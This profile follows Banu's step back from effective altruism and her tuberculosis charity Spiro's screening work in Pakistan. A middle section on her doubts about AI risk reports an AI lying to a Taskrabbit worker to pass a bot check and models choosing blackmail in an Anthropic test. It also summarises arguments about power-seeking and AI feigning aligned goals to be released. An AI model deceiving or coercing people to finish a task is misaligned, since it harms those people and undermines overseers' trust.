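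The main opposing argument was that a movement does less good if its leading thinkers feel pressure to distort their beliefs. It came from a Black Nigerian commenter living in Britain, who found the email distasteful but thought slightly better of Bostrom for not pretending to hold more acceptable views. Another user answered that such statements hurt Black members and make the movement less effective.

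The other argument was about the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It had considered and then rejected a grant to a group linked to a far-right Swedish newspaper. Some users thought the institute's critics had been uncharitable and owed it apologies. Banu agreed that people should generally be charitable, but she argued that some anger was better than none, because an organisation can't learn how badly it has hurt people if they have to hide it. She guessed that writing a carefully qualified comment while upset could take her half a working day, so strictly requiring such comments would leave the discussion to people who cared less. Her opponents had a point about haste, though, since one critic had already apologised for jumping to conclusions.

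Banu still has ties to the movement as a trustee of Giving What We Can UK, whose pledges she signed as a student. Persuading people to give is a kind of community building, but she had said only that she wanted to step away from such work "at least for a bit".

### Her doubts about AI

Banu wrote that she was "relatively less convinced" of existential risk from AI. She especially doubted that AI was likely to become agentic, deceptive, strategically aware and power-seeking. In the usual version of this argument, such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks like research and persuasion, carries out its own plans, and understands what it would gain from power over people. She also worried about the quality of reasoning in the debate. She remained concerned about many other dangers from advanced AI, but didn't list them.

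The counterarguments she linked to included Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022). Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, divided the case for existential risk into three steps: that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be disastrous for humans, and that the systems will probably be able to take control. She then listed gaps in each step.

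Grace's strongest point against the kind of AI that Banu doubted concerns the first step. A perfect maximiser always does whatever best serves its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to seize resources, which help with nearly everything. But no physical system can do all the calculation this requires, and real systems pursue their goals much less thoroughly. A thermostat keeps a room warm without trying to secure its fuel supply. Grace thought that useful AI might also fall well short of maximising, and that companies would have a commercial reason to keep it that way if more single-minded systems kept causing damage. She imagined an AI that makes Walmart profitable through planning and forecasting without trying to manipulate everybody's brains.

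This is a good argument against treating catastrophe as nearly certain, because it shows that a system can be very capable without wanting control of everything. It doesn't show how close companies will come to building a maximiser. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", though she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. A person could agree with all of this and still choose to work on AI. For Banu, though, a lower probability mattered a lot, because her case rested mainly on people alive today.

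Grace also allowed for a dangerous exception. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its makers' goals so that they will release it. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything.

### What models have done since

Some evidence of deception by AI was already public when Banu wrote her note. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* recounts that in early 2023 an AI hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve the visual puzzles that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether he was working for a robot, the AI told a minor lie to finish its task, saying no and claiming to have a vision impairment.

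A later test found more serious behaviour when Anthropic made leading models choose between failing at a task and succeeding through a harmful act such as blackmail. According to 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power*, the models consistently chose the harmful act. This is clear evidence that they can act this way, but little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the situation to force that choice.

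These cases show models acting as agents and using deception or coercion to finish a task. They are weaker evidence for the other two traits Banu listed, strategic awareness and power-seeking. Lying to get past a puzzle fits Grace's picture of limited goals, but blackmail doesn't, because in that picture AI systems "rarely do anything shocking". Grace also thought demand might be mostly for tools that don't act as agents, but companies now use agents widely. On balance, the evidence since 2023 has somewhat weakened the case for Banu's doubts, though it hasn't shown that a catastrophe is likely.

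Banu doesn't appear to have revisited the question in public. Her main posts since then have been about tuberculosis.

### Founding a tuberculosis charity

Roxanne Heston, who had worked on AI policy in the US government and at think tanks, started looking for an idea with Banu about halfway through the 2023 incubator. The programme's researchers had already studied tuberculosis screening for children who live with a patient, and estimated that it could save a life for about $3,600. Banu and Heston launched Spiro that November and sought $198,000 for its first year. Charity Entrepreneurship gave them stipends and advice, but no seed grant because they were starting outside its usual schedule.

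Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. People can carry the bacteria without being ill, and a course of antibiotics at that stage can prevent the disease. Young children who live with a patient are at particular risk. In Pakistan, only about 5% of people who live with a patient receive preventive medicine.

Spiro designs and monitors the programme, and local organisations deliver it. After a hospital diagnoses someone with tuberculosis, a health worker visits the patient's home. If a child under five lives there, the worker calls a doctor, who asks about symptoms and prescribes preventive medicine if there is no sign of active disease. The child can start it immediately. Anyone with symptoms has to go to hospital, and so does everyone over five, because they need an X-ray before starting the medicine.

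The medicine combines isoniazid, which stops the bacteria building their cell walls, with rifapentine, which stops them multiplying. Patients take 12 weekly doses. In the pilot, children under two had to take isoniazid every day for six months because Pakistan hadn't yet approved the shorter course for them. Spiro later helped the national programme obtain 10,000 courses of a child-friendly version that dissolves in water. A course costs $7 to $10, and the government usually pays for it with money from the Global Fund, a large international health funder. Spiro spends its own money mainly on reaching people.

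The pilot began in late 2024 at a federal tuberculosis hospital in Rawalpindi that had offered no services for children under five. Over three months, the team followed 167 patients and about 950 people who lived with them. It screened 89% of the children under five, and nearly all of those offered the medicine started taking it. The programme cost less than $20 per person screened.

The pilot had no comparison group, but the hospital had been offering these children nothing, so the pilot is good evidence that home visits can get medicine to them. It is weaker evidence about how many of them avoided the disease. Independent research in Pakistan also gives reason for caution. *Tuberculosis-Preventive Treatment for Household Contacts at Health Facility and Community Settings* (2025) found that offering services in the community raised the share of people who had a clinical evaluation by 12.4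 percentage points, but raised the share who completed every step, including the treatment, by only 5.9 points. That study included adults, so it doesn't directly test what Spiro can achieve with small children.

### GiveWell's grant and the cost of saving a life

In February 2025, GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, recommended a $247,118 grant to Spiro. The money filled the gap in Spiro's budget of about $470,000 for the year. GiveWell had already recommended $15.1 million over five years for a similar programme in India, run by the much larger Clinton Health Access Initiative. It saw Spiro as a cheap way to learn how this kind of programme worked in another country. Banu later said the timing had helped, because GiveWell was keen on young charities and had already investigated similar work.

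In *Spiro — Tuberculosis Household Contact Management in Pakistan* (2025), GiveWell assumed that Spiro would reach 6,900 children under five in 2025 and that 75% of them would start medicine they wouldn't otherwise have had. About 30% of those children would be carrying the bacteria, and 19% of the carriers would fall ill without the medicine. GiveWell assumed that the medicine prevents 56% of those illnesses. Multiplying these figures gives about 164 cases averted. Around 24% of such cases would be fatal, so the programme would prevent 39 deaths, or 44 after an allowance for children found to have active disease during the visits.

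Dividing the full budget by 44 gives about $10,700 per child's life saved. But preventing these deaths makes up only 38% of the benefits that GiveWell counted. It also included reductions in lasting lung damage and medical bills, gains in later income, and help for older household members. Altogether, it estimated that Spiro would do about eight times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor households. This comparison uses GiveWell's older estimate of the value of cash, which it kept as a benchmark. It now thinks cash is three to four times as good as that, which would make Spiro two to three times as good as cash.

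Spiro's own estimates are more favourable:

| Estimate | Made by | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Spiro | The programme at scale, without the founders' pay | 17 times cash |
| February 2025 | GiveWell | The full 2025 budget | 8 times cash |
| July 2026 | Spiro | All 30 districts of Sindh | About 10 times cash, or $5,000 per life saved |

Leaving out the founders' pay makes some sense for a large programme, where two salaries are a small share of the cost, but in 2025 they were a large share. GiveWell hadn't examined the 17-fold estimate closely. In her 2026 update, Banu wrote that the medicine cuts the chance of a child's infection becoming active disease by 90%, whereas GiveWell's model uses 56%. She said that Spiro's estimates were very uncertain and that readers might prefer to trust GiveWell's.

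GiveWell was also concerned that the pilot might have succeeded because its local partner was exceptionally good, and that other donors might have filled the funding gap anyway. It gave Spiro only a 40% chance of screening 6,900 young children by the end of 2025. It also disclosed that one of its employees had advised Spiro during the incubator.

Spiro almost certainly fell short of that number. By July 2026 it had given preventive medicine to a little over 3,000 children under five in total, and most of the young children it screens start the medicine. Unless it also spent much less than planned, its work in 2025 was probably less cost-effective than GiveWell had estimated.

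### Sindh

Spiro had planned to grow mainly in Punjab, Pakistan's largest province. Then foreign aid cuts ended American-funded tuberculosis work in some districts of Sindh, and Spiro started there in September 2025 with 19 public hospitals across seven districts. It soon had to pause visits for about three months because of worries about the supply of medicine.

The programme restarted in January 2026 and reached more children in a couple of months than the Rawalpindi hospital had in a year and a half. It screened about 84% of under-fives, and about 77% started the medicine. These results partly answer GiveWell's worry about the pilot, since a different partner achieved them in both towns and countryside.

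The results for people over five were much weaker. To save money, Spiro hadn't placed full-time staff in the new hospitals, and at first it hadn't concentrated on this group. The results have since improved, but mainly because one or two of the larger hospitals did better, and Banu wrote that she didn't think Spiro had solved the problem. These weaker results could also lower the cost-effectiveness estimate, because older household members accounted for 21% of the benefits in GiveWell's calculation. That share was a placeholder that GiveWell hadn't tried to model.

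Heston left once the programmes were established, and after a three-month handover Banu became the only chief executive. When a forum user asked what might have kept her co-founder there longer, Banu said she no longer thought it was always ideal for two founders to stay long term. Several charities from the same incubator had lost a founder after about two years, and that had seemed right for them. She also listed Spiro's dependence on her as one of its main risks, and said her capacity was limiting its growth.

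### From 7 districts to 30

By July 2026, Spiro had given preventive medicine to more than 5,900 people of all ages. American funding for finding and screening patients' households in another 15 districts of Sindh was about to end. The Rural Support Programmes Network (RSPN) had worked on what appears to be the same project and listed it as running from August 2023 to August 2026, so it may have reached its planned end without a replacement. The provincial government invited Spiro to take over those districts and add eight that had never had such a service. Together with Spiro's existing seven, these districts would cover the whole province.

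Banu asked individual donors for $512,000 because large funders couldn't decide quickly enough, and Spiro had raised it by 29 August. The money pays for the first six months of the expansion. Before the appeal, Spiro's total funding gap for 2026 and 2027 was about $1.8 million.

If the expansion works, Spiro will serve about 35,000 tuberculosis patients a year, up from about 6,000. It estimates that this could save roughly 285 lives a year. That is a very large increase in patients for an organisation that hasn't yet had consistent results for older household members, and a new partner will run about half the districts. Spiro planned to start with the largest hospitals and add the rest in stages between October 2026 and January 2027. It doesn't appear to have published results from the new districts yet.

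In Punjab, Spiro now hopes to train the government's community health workers instead of running a separate service. These workers already go door to door, so adding tuberculosis to their work could be cheaper than sending someone to visit only patients' homes. Banu expects this kind of programme to reach at most a few hundred thousand people a year, even if it expands to other countries.
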